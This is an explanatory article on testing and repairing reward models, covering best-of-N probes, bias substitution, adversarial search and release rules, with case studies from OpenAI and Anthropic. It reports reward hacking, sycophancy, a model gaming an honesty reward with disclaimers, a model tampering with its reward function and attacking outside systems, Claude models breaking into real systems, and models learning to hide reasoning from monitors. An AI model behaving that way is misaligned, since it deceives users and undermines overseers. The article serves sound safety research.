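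If the penalty is strong, the average scores of the two groups determine the direction of the change. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, and a few extreme responses can reverse the direction. Suppose that a user states a false belief and the policy agrees half the time. Every correction scores 1.0. Of the agreeing responses, 99% score 0.5 and 1% score 2.0, so corrections score almost half a point higher on average. With β = 0.5, agreement falls from 50% to 30%, consistent with the averages. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.5%, because the policy moves towards the rare agreeing responses that score 2.0.

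A tester who sees only the reward model's choices can't tell from a high win rate whether an attribute raises or lowers the average score. If an attribute raises the score by 0.1 in nine pairs out of ten and lowers it by 2.0 in the tenth, it wins 90% of the pairs but lowers the average score by 0.11.

Shapira and colleagues tested how well the average gap predicts behaviour, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

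They then sampled ordinary responses from a different policy and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples increased, the share of sycophantic selections rose on prompts where endorsement had the higher average score and fell on the others. The responses used to measure the gap came from a different model than the ones being selected, so this agreement wasn't guaranteed by the setup. A gap measured on written examples can evidently predict what happens to a policy's own samples.

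They also found that a policy was more sycophantic after PPO than before. That comparison pools all the prompts, including the majority on which the reward models favoured correction, so it doesn't test whether the gap predicts the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Probing with best-of-N selection

A tester can observe optimisation directly, without training anything, by sampling many responses and looking at those the reward model would select. The steps are:

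1. Take the policy that training will start from and a few hundred prompts of the kind it will train on. Sample perhaps 64 responses to each prompt.
2. Score all of them.
3. For N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, split each prompt's responses into random groups of N and keep the highest-scoring response in each group. The same 64 scores serve every value of N.
4. Measure how often each attribute appears among the selected responses at each N.
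5. Show a reference judge each selected response beside a random response to the same prompt, and record how often the judge prefers the selected one.
6. Read the responses with the largest lead over the average for their own prompt. Raw scores would mostly pick out prompts with high offsets.

Two benchmarks help interpret the attribute rates. If the attribute is unrelated to the score, its rate stays at p for every N. If every response with the attribute outscores every response without it, the selected response has the attribute whenever at least one of the N samples does, which gives a maximum rate of 1 − (1 − p)^N.

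*Alignment Tampering* reports rates for a policy that mentioned "AI" in almost half its responses, when a reward model that had learned to favour such responses selected from the policy's outputs.

| N | Measured rate | Rate if the keyword had no connection with the score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 45.4% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 45.4% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 45.4% | 99.2% |
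| 16 | 97.2% | 45.4% | Almost 100% |

The measured rates are close to the ceiling, so responses with the keyword nearly always won. If the policy uses the keyword more often on some prompts than on others, the true ceiling is somewhat lower than the table shows, and the measured rates are even closer to it.

The judge's verdicts show whether higher scores still mean better responses. If the average score keeps rising with N while the selected responses' win rate with the judge levels off or falls, the reward model is overrating something in the responses. But a rising win rate doesn't rule out a problem. In the main experiment in *Alignment Tampering*, the win rate rose at every step from N = 1 to N = 16, while the share of responses with the keyword rose from 20% to 60%.

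Step 6 matters because rare responses can get very high scores. In the invented example of the user with a false belief, only one response in 200 agrees and scores 2.0. With best-of-16 selection, the 16 samples would include such a response for about 8% of prompts. For the other prompts, selection would almost always pick a correction, so agreement would appear to drop sharply. A tester who read the responses with the largest leads would find the agreeing ones immediately.

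### Why four reward models passed a keyword test and still selected the keyword

The same study shows that a policy can acquire a bias from a reward model that doesn't have it. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model so that, at least when the prompt contained the phrase "can you", its responses were either helpful and safe with repeated mentions of AI, or unhelpful or harmful with none. When GPT-4.1 ranked four of this policy's responses to each prompt, those that mentioned AI had an average rank of 1.73, compared with 2.59 for those that didn't.

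They then tested four public reward models that had not been used to train this policy. They first ran the paired keyword test that their own reward model had failed, and all four scored the version without "AI" higher. But when they used each one for best-of-N selection among the policy's responses, the share of selected responses containing the keyword rose with N.

| Reward model | Keyword version wins in the paired test | Average gap in the paired test | Average gap among the policy's own responses |
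|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

Both gaps are the average score with the keyword minus the average score without it. The paired test holds quality constant and measures the effect of the keyword alone, which is −4.5 points for Skywork. Selection acts on whole responses, and in this policy's output the keyword came with a helpful answer. If the two effects add, the better answer added about 36 points to Skywork's score. The gaps in the last column pool different prompts, so differences between prompts may account for part of them, but they can't explain the rising rates because selection always takes place within a prompt.

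The paired test correctly showed that these reward models do not favour the word "AI". The models were also right to prefer the helpful responses, and the fault lay in the policy. Comparing ordinary responses is a poor way to isolate an attribute's effect on the score. But to predict what selection will amplify, a tester needs to compare the policy's own responses without controlling for their other features.

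Further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers built a policy whose responses with the keyword were only slightly better, the rate still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% between N = 1 and N = 16. When the two kinds of response were about equally good, the rate did not rise. These experiments used reward models trained on each policy's own responses.

The policy was artificial, and the paper leaves open whether anything similar happens in ordinary training. A mild version seems plausible, since a policy's more careful answers may well share a habit, such as a stock opening phrase. That possibility is a good reason to run the best-of-N probe with the actual starting policy, because a substitute won't have the same habits.

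Running both tests on the same attribute helps to locate the cause:

| Paired test | Rate in best-of-N selection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute raises the score | Rises | The reward model's bias is affecting selection |
| Attribute raises the score | Stays flat | The policy rarely writes it, or it comes with something that scores badly |
| Attribute has no effect or lowers the score | Rises | In this policy's responses, it comes with quality or with another favoured attribute |
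| Attribute has no effect | Stays flat | No sign of a problem at this strength of selection |

For the third row, retraining the reward model to dislike the attribute may not help much. The researchers used the tampered preference data to train three reward models designed to resist spurious features, and none solved the problem. With one of them, the bias rate under PPO still reached 100%. The other two kept it to 59% and 67%, but the policies trained with them beat the starting policy in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, against more than 90% for the policy trained with the first.

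### Removing one bias can strengthen another

When a tester finds that the reward model is biased toward some attribute, the obvious repair is to subtract a penalty from the score of every response with that attribute. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that keeps a policy from becoming more sycophantic than it was at the start. It equals β × log(m₁/m₀) when m₁ is larger than m₀, and zero otherwise. If the attribute adds the same amount δ to the score of every response that has it, the penalty is δ. Using the penalty in training requires a reliable automatic detector for the attribute, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

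Even an accurate penalty can have a side effect that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Once an attribute no longer raises the score, the remaining differences in score come from other features, and training amplifies those instead. The researchers demonstrated this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

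| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers' explanation is that penalising length discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

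The rise in stated confidence is too small to explain the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave out intermediate facts that help the policy reach the right answer. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success.

It is hard to predict which attribute will take over. In the training runs, a length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy, although a separate analysis gave reason to expect an increase. In that analysis of 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts about personal conflicts, responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't.

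Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published length correction on five reward models. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools responses to different prompts, while selection only compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected models now favoured shorter responses, three of them more strongly than their original length preference in either direction. On school maths problems, all five corrected models favoured longer responses, and best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model. A tester should therefore compute the correlation with length separately for each prompt, then average the results, before trusting a correction.

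A tester can't distinguish a successful correction from a substitution using scores on a fixed set of responses, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that a tester can do so by comparing policies optimised with and without the correction. This requires measuring both true quality and a list of other attributes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two starting policies from different model families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

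They found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another attribute. Twelve showed that the optimised policy had improved, but not what had happened to other attributes. The recommended measurements are also limited, because training can still push the policy towards an attribute they don't cover.

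### When a short training run is worth its cost

Best-of-N selection can only pick from responses the starting policy writes. Even if responses with an attribute always score highest, raising the attribute's rate from 10% to 86% takes at least 19 samples per prompt. An attribute that appears once in 1,000 responses can reach at most 1.6% with N = 16. Training to the optimum with β = 0.1 and an advantage of 1.0 would take it to 96%. Reinforcement learning can reach that rate because it samples again after every update, so a response type that was rare at first becomes common enough to reinforce.

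*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when reward hacking will take hold, which it defines as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses show it. The starting policy alone was not enough to predict this, because several parts of the training recipe also affected how hacking developed. A short training run is therefore most informative when it uses the intended policy, prompts and settings, and its results may not carry over to another recipe.

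In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with 8 billion parameters in about 12 hours on 16 A100 processors. That is about 192 processor-hours, compared with 32 for training the reward model. In their experiments with real preference data, policies trained on an ordinary reward model peaked in quality after about 80 steps. A run meant to reveal reward hacking has to continue past the point where quality peaks, so finding none after 50 steps is weak evidence that none would appear by step 500.

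If developers will use the reward model only to select among samples, a training run adds nothing, because the best-of-N probe already reproduces the intended use. A run is useful when the reward model will train a policy for many steps, especially after someone has corrected it for a bias. It is also useful when the probe finds signs of a problem but too little evidence to confirm it, such as a few bad responses with very high scores. During the run, the tester saves copies of the policy at intervals and takes the same measurements on each copy as in the probe.

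A run like this needs a large number of scores but no access to the reward model's weights.

### Searching for bad responses that score high

Sampling and short runs show what a policy is likely to do. Testers can also search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, including ones an ordinary policy is unlikely to write. They don't need a list of suspected attributes to do this.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, by Pathmanathan and Huang, presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's scores to search for responses it misjudges. A language model that normally produces good responses proposes likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses among them to lower the score while keeping the response good and readable. The reverse procedure looks for bad responses with high scores. A response counts as a failure if its score puts its preference pair in the wrong order. REFORM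 needs only scores from the reward model, but it needs many of them. With ten candidate tokens at each step, for example, a 200-token response takes 2,000 scores. These are scores of unfinished text, so they are an imperfect guide to the score of the complete response.

The researchers applied REFORM to reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Random changes and attribute-based rewriting could find bad responses with high scores but mostly failed to find good responses with low ones, whereas REFORM found both. Without being directed to test for them, it also exposed errors on multilingual text in the Qwen models but not in the Mistral one. The preprint version of *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* reports an advantage only for good responses with low scores. For bad responses with high scores, REFORM did about as well as the simpler methods and covered fewer cases. That limits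 its use for predicting reward hacking, because optimisation pushes a policy towards text that scores too high.

To repair the reward model, they generated failures for 5% of the training pairs, added them with the correct ranking and retrained the model. They then checked how much accuracy fell when another language model made test responses wordier, capitalised or misspelled harmful words, or repeated harmful phrases. They report that robustness improved by an average of 35 to 45% and that accuracy on unaltered pairs was preserved. No person checked the new training pairs, so some of the supposed failures may have been correct scores.

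Bukharin and colleagues train a policy to do the search. They reward it for responses that the target reward model scores above its usual level for the prompt but a second reward model scores very low. They use the second model in place of a judge during training, because strong disagreement between the two models usually means the response is unusual and bad. In a test with a simulated judge, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for the responses the search produced (−0.70).

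They ran the search on three highly ranked reward models. The table shows how often each judge confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse of two responses. The last column gives the human result for an ordinary policy that the researchers had trained for three times the optimal duration.

| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | People, over-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
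| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model to text without punctuation. Responses that got undeservedly high scores from one Nemotron model did not get them from the other, so a tester has to repeat the search for each reward model.

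People confirmed 83% of the middle model's failures, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The researchers suggest that language-model judges can be misled by the same responses as the reward model. The scoring rule may explain part of the difference, because it required a language-model judge to pick the same winner in both orders of presentation. The human figures are based on only 50 pairs per method.

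As the last column shows, the over-trained policies often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Finding a terrible response with a high score doesn't show that ordinary training would reach it within a given number of steps. The search shows how wrong the scores can be, while the best-of-N probe and the short run give a better idea of how soon those errors would matter.

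The repair nevertheless made ordinary training more stable. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, in which a normal response was preferred to one from the search, and retrained the reward model from scratch. With the new reward model, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The best quality they reached in the simulated setting was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that reward hacking began later. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, too little to reveal the difference. Adding many more such pairs made the trained policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

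Two rounds of search and repair brought the total computing time to 672 processor-hours, three times that of ordinary training. After the second round, the search no longer succeeded. The repaired reward model may still have faults, because the search looks for disagreement between two reward models and misses any bad response that both score too highly.

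## Placing the tests in a training pipeline

OpenAI has publicly described two cases in which a reward signal changed a released chatbot in ways the company did not want, and none of its pre-release tests stopped the release.

### How a reward for a nerdy style spread goblins

Late in 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to one reward signal, which encouraged a playful, nerdy style. OpenAI used that signal to train "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT.

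OpenAI first measured the words after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar and the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming. Mentions rose again after GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke them down by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

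OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to audit the reward signals. Within each task, the audit compared the scores of outputs that the model had written during reinforcement learning, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against those that didn't. The Nerdy signal stood out because it scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The audit compared ordinary outputs rather than counterfactual pairs, so those with goblins may also have been more playful, which the signal was supposed to reward. To isolate the word's effect, a tester would replace "goblin" with "problem" in the same sentence and score it again. The 76.2% also reflects only the direction of each difference, and OpenAI does not give the sizes or the number of datasets. If there were 21 independent datasets, the signal would have favoured creatures in 16, and a signal with no preference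 would favour them in at least that many in about one audit in 75.

The Nerdy signal applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion as with them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful outputs, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI then reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

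No evaluation score collapsed and no training metric jumped. A single "little goblin" is harmless, so a judge who reads one response has little reason to object. The fault shows up only in how often the word appears across many responses, which nobody was measuring. Comparing word frequencies between successive versions of the policy could have revealed it, even if nobody suspected that word in advance.

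The delay made the repair harder. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

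### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both posts give the company's own early assessments, and neither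 includes scores.

Changes to the reward that each pass a test separately can fail it together. Suppose the primary signal lowers the score of a sycophantic response by 0.5 and two new signals each raise it by 0.3. Adding one new signal leaves a net penalty of 0.2, but adding both produces a net bonus of 0.1. A tester should therefore score the pairs with the combined reward, giving each signal the weight it will have in training.

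OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | Staff talking with the model | Some testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and questions on topics such as suicide | Nothing that blocked the launch |
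| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

The user trial relied partly on the same kind of clicks that the update had added to the reward, so it was not an independent check. A policy trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them, whether or not its answers are better.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. Despite the testers' misgivings, the company launched the update because the user data was positive. It later called this the wrong decision, and has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment.

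### Five points at which tests can run

The goblin case requires a search, because no one would have listed goblins as a suspected bias. Sycophancy was already a known risk, so a paired test before the launch could have measured it. The table shows where each kind of test fits, and its last column is a suggestion.

| Point | Suitable test | Reason to stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Count how often labellers chose responses with each pattern | An unwanted pattern predicts the label | Whoever owns the labelling guidelines |
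| New reward model, before use | Paired and perturbation tests; best-of-N with the starting policy | A result outside limits set in advance | Someone outside the reward-model team |
| Logged outputs during training | Same-task score comparison for words and other features | A feature scores higher and is becoming more common | Anyone on call can pause; the training lead and an evaluator restart |
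| After the policy has changed | The best-of-N probe again, on a saved copy, with new human labels | Reward rises while the judge's win rate falls | The training lead and an evaluator |
| After release | Frequencies in real use, by product setting; user complaints | An attribute passes its limit, or complaints agree | A release owner who can order a rollback |

At the data stage, testers should also check the responses that earlier models wrote, since mentions of goblins entered GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data through such responses. They should check user ratings too. Before turning thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward, a team can compare how often the answers in each group agree with the user.

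The best time to run the full set of tests is when a reward model is new, because every repair is still possible. According to Sodhi and colleagues, the options are to collect new data, retrain the reward model or add another signal before scaling up reinforcement learning. If a team finds a fault after reinforcement learning has begun, it may also have to undo what the policy has learned.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the third point. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the training environments (the tasks and the programs that score them) and resumed training. Without a copy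 saved before this behavior began, Anthropic would have had to train it out or start again.

Faults in scoring can cause problems much broader than a verbal tic. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. The model had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training.

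A stop rule needs a default for when nobody is sure whether to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for security. If automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A biased score rarely justifies such a short deadline, but the same default would work over a few days, with training paused if nobody has explained by then why a feature is spreading.

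At the fourth point, the policy writes text that the reward model never scored in the earlier tests, so a reward model that passed them may now fail. Testers should also measure each attribute without any special instructions, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy prompt. If the attribute rises both with and without those instructions, the habit has spread.

After release, an overall count can hide the cause of a problem. The total number of goblin mentions in late 2025 had not worried anyone, but the breakdown by personality pointed to the reward signal. Response time also matters. OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

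Correctly flagging a fault does little good if the wrong person can dismiss the flag. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have stayed. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. Developers' public safety policies also contain little evidence of independent control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers. Seven got 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. These policies cover severe risks, so arrangements for ordinary reward faults may differ.

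### A release rule with thresholds

The following rule is an illustration, with invented limits and results. It derives the limit on bias strength, δ, from the factor exp(δ/β) by which training to the optimum multiplies an attribute's odds. If the team plans to use a penalty weight β of 0.5 and can accept a doubling of the odds, the limit is

δ = β × ln 2 = 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35

With β = 0.1, the limit would be 0.07, so a reward model that passes for one training run may fail for another.

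For each listed attribute and each kind of prompt, the team measures the bias strength and the reference judge's win rate, both with 95% confidence intervals. It also records the share of responses with the attribute before and after best-of-16 selection from the starting policy. There are four possible results:

- **Block** if the whole interval for bias strength is above 0.35 and the whole interval for the win rate is below 0.5.
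- **Pass** if the whole interval for bias strength is between −0.35 and 0.35 and selection less than doubles the odds.
- **Pass with a note** if the reward model favours the attribute and the whole interval for the win rate is above 0.5.
- **Hold** in all other cases, until more pairs or human labels settle the matter.

| Attribute | Bias strength | Judge's win rate | Share before and after selection | Result |
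|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.79) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) | 10% to 24% | Block |
| Numbered steps in how-to answers | 0.80 (0.61 to 0.99) | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.68) | 30% to 55% | Pass with a note |
| Closing with an offer of help | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) | 0.49 (0.40 to 0.58) | 20% to 23% | Pass |
| Praising the question | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.40) | 8% to 11% | Hold |
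| Goblins and gremlins | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.42 (0.33 to 0.51) | 0.2% to 0.9% | Hold |

The interval for praise includes values above and below 0.35, so the team doesn't yet know whether the bias is acceptable. A rule that blocked only proven faults would let this bias through, and a team could then pass every test by using very few pairs.

The goblin result comes from selection alone. The word hardly changes the score, but selection raises its share from 0.2% to 0.9%, so the word probably appears alongside something the reward model scores highly, such as a playful tone. The 300 prompts, with 64 responses each, give 1,200 groups of 16. At 0.2%, two or three of the selected responses would contain the word, but 11 do, which is unlikely to be chance. The team should read those 11 responses before deciding.

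At the release deadline, a hold blocks the launch unless someone outside the training team accepts the risk in writing. The rule also needs a way to add attributes to test. If two testers independently say that a model feels off, the team asks them to describe what they noticed and runs a paired test on it before launch. For GPT-4o, this would have produced a measurement of the misgivings to weigh against the favourable user data.

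### Removing the signal or relabelling the data

The quickest response to a failed test is to drop the faulty signal. This stops training from reinforcing the behavior, but the policy keeps what it has already learned. OpenAI has not published how much removing the Nerdy reward alone reduced creature words. GPT-5.4 used them less because the personality was retired, and GPT-5.5 still had the habit. A team that finds the fault during training may also need to return to an earlier copy of the policy and filter the data that the affected policy produced.

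Dropping a signal also loses whatever was useful in it. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a team might keep the signal at a lower weight and repeat the paired tests on the new combination.

Relabelling makes more sense when the labellers' choices caused the bias. Only pairs where one response has the attribute and the other lacks it need new labels, ideally from people whose instructions mention the attribute. If the original labellers expressed a real preference that the developer doesn't want to train on, relabelling won't help until the developer changes the guidelines.

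### Adding counterfactual training pairs

If the labels are sound but the reward model has learned a shortcut from them, the developer can add pairs in which the shortcut doesn't work. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that does this without a list of suspected shortcuts. A language model first names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the better version gets the "preferred" label.

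Crome also adds tied pairs. It takes two answers and puts them under an unrelated question. For instance, a detailed and a vague answer about photosynthesis might appear under a question about train times. Neither is any use there, so the detailed one should not score higher just because it is longer or better organised. For a tied pair with a score gap of Δ, the training loss is

−½ × [log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)]

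This is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at Δ = 2. The researchers keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. These are the accuracies on RewardBench for scalar reward models built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
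|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Chat Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome's average was 5 to 17 points above ordinary training and 1 to 5.5 points above RRM. Most of the advantage over RRM came from safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on Chat in five of the six comparisons and on Chat Hard in three.

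The researchers also rebuilt reWordBench's perturbation tests, which they had not used in training. One version of Crome was the most accurate under 21 of 23 perturbations. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% on the perturbed pairs, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead over RRM on those pairs comes from its higher accuracy on the original ones. Tied pairs helped in every form the researchers tried, including the paraphrases that Wu and colleagues had used.

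For best-of-N selection, GPT-4 compared the responses that Crome and an ordinary reward model picked for 2,985 prompts. With 4 candidates per prompt, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. The researchers describe this as a consistent gain with increasing N, but at every N Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, so the margin grew because there were fewer ties.

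None of these results shows that Crome removes a particular bias, such as a preference for flattery. The language model that lists the important qualities could include a warm, agreeable tone, and the new pairs would then strengthen sycophancy. A team that uses Crome after a failed paired test should repeat that test afterward.

### Correcting the scores at inference

A correction at inference changes the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. Shinoda and colleagues compared three such corrections. The simplest subtracts 0.001 points for each character in the response. Another uses many scored responses to estimate how the score tends to vary with length, then subtracts the estimate. Both need only scores from the model, so an outside customer can apply them too.

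The third correction is their own method, Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM), which requires the weights. It finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores a response, CIRM sets each of those neurons to its median value. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model, GRM, and under 0.1% in another, FsfairX.

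CIRM changed benchmark scores only slightly. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose by 0.17 points for GRM and 0.12 for FsfairX, or roughly three or four pairs out of 2,500. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the better response has the plainer style, GRM gained 1.9 points and FsfairX lost 0.8. The RM-Bench results are more informative, because the researchers chose the neurons using other pairs from RewardBench.

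To measure the effect on a policy, they used each corrected reward model to relabel responses to 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on the labels with DPO. The table shows how often a Llama 3 8B policy trained on GRM's labels beat GPT-4 Turbo. The adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Correction | Adjusted win rate | Plain win rate | Average length of answers |
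|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| Penalty per character | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| Estimated effect of length | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 |
| CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |

In all four combinations of policy and reward model, the penalty per character raised the adjusted win rate and lowered the plain one, each by 3 to 7 points. CIRM also raised the adjusted rate in all four, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, but lowered the plain rate in only one. It didn't make the answers in the table shorter. With FsfairX, it left the share of pairs in which the longer response got the "preferred" label unchanged at about 63%, so reduced length bias can't explain the gains there. Some of those gains were only about 2 points and may be noise.

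Any of these repairs can shift the bias to another attribute, as the length penalty did in Lamparth and colleagues' training runs. Shinoda and colleagues saw a small sign of this when they penalised length in GRM's scores. A Gemma 2 policy trained on the resulting labels used 0.66 exclamation marks per answer instead of 0.50. After a repair, the team should therefore retest every attribute on the list, with new pairs, before lifting a block.

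### Keeping some tests out of training

Adding the pairs from a failed test to the preference data may well fix the fault, but a pass on those pairs then shows only that the reward model has learned them. New pairs made with the same prompts and rewriter have the same problem, because the reward model may have learned to recognise the rewriter's style.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from reinforcement learning. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. More levels would reveal the mistake only if the coin were somewhere else.

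A team can divide its test pairs into two sets before the first test. The repair set is for diagnosis and repair, and anyone may train on it. The team keeps the release set private and uses it only for release decisions. This set has different prompts, different rewriters and a few attributes that the repair set does not cover. Each failed release attempt reveals something about the release set, so the team should record every use and replace the pairs from time to time.

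Anthropic used a separate evaluation this way when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. It tested whether changes in training had reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour lowered the rate of such reasoning on an evaluation held out of training. Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe, because they had never included a similar situation.

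Tests can also enter training by accident. In 2026, Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused some of its runs to train on the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because a model rewarded or penalized for its reasoning may learn to hide it. Anthropic later added a monitor to its training environments and adapted it so that training would not teach the model to evade it.

### How much the laboratories have published

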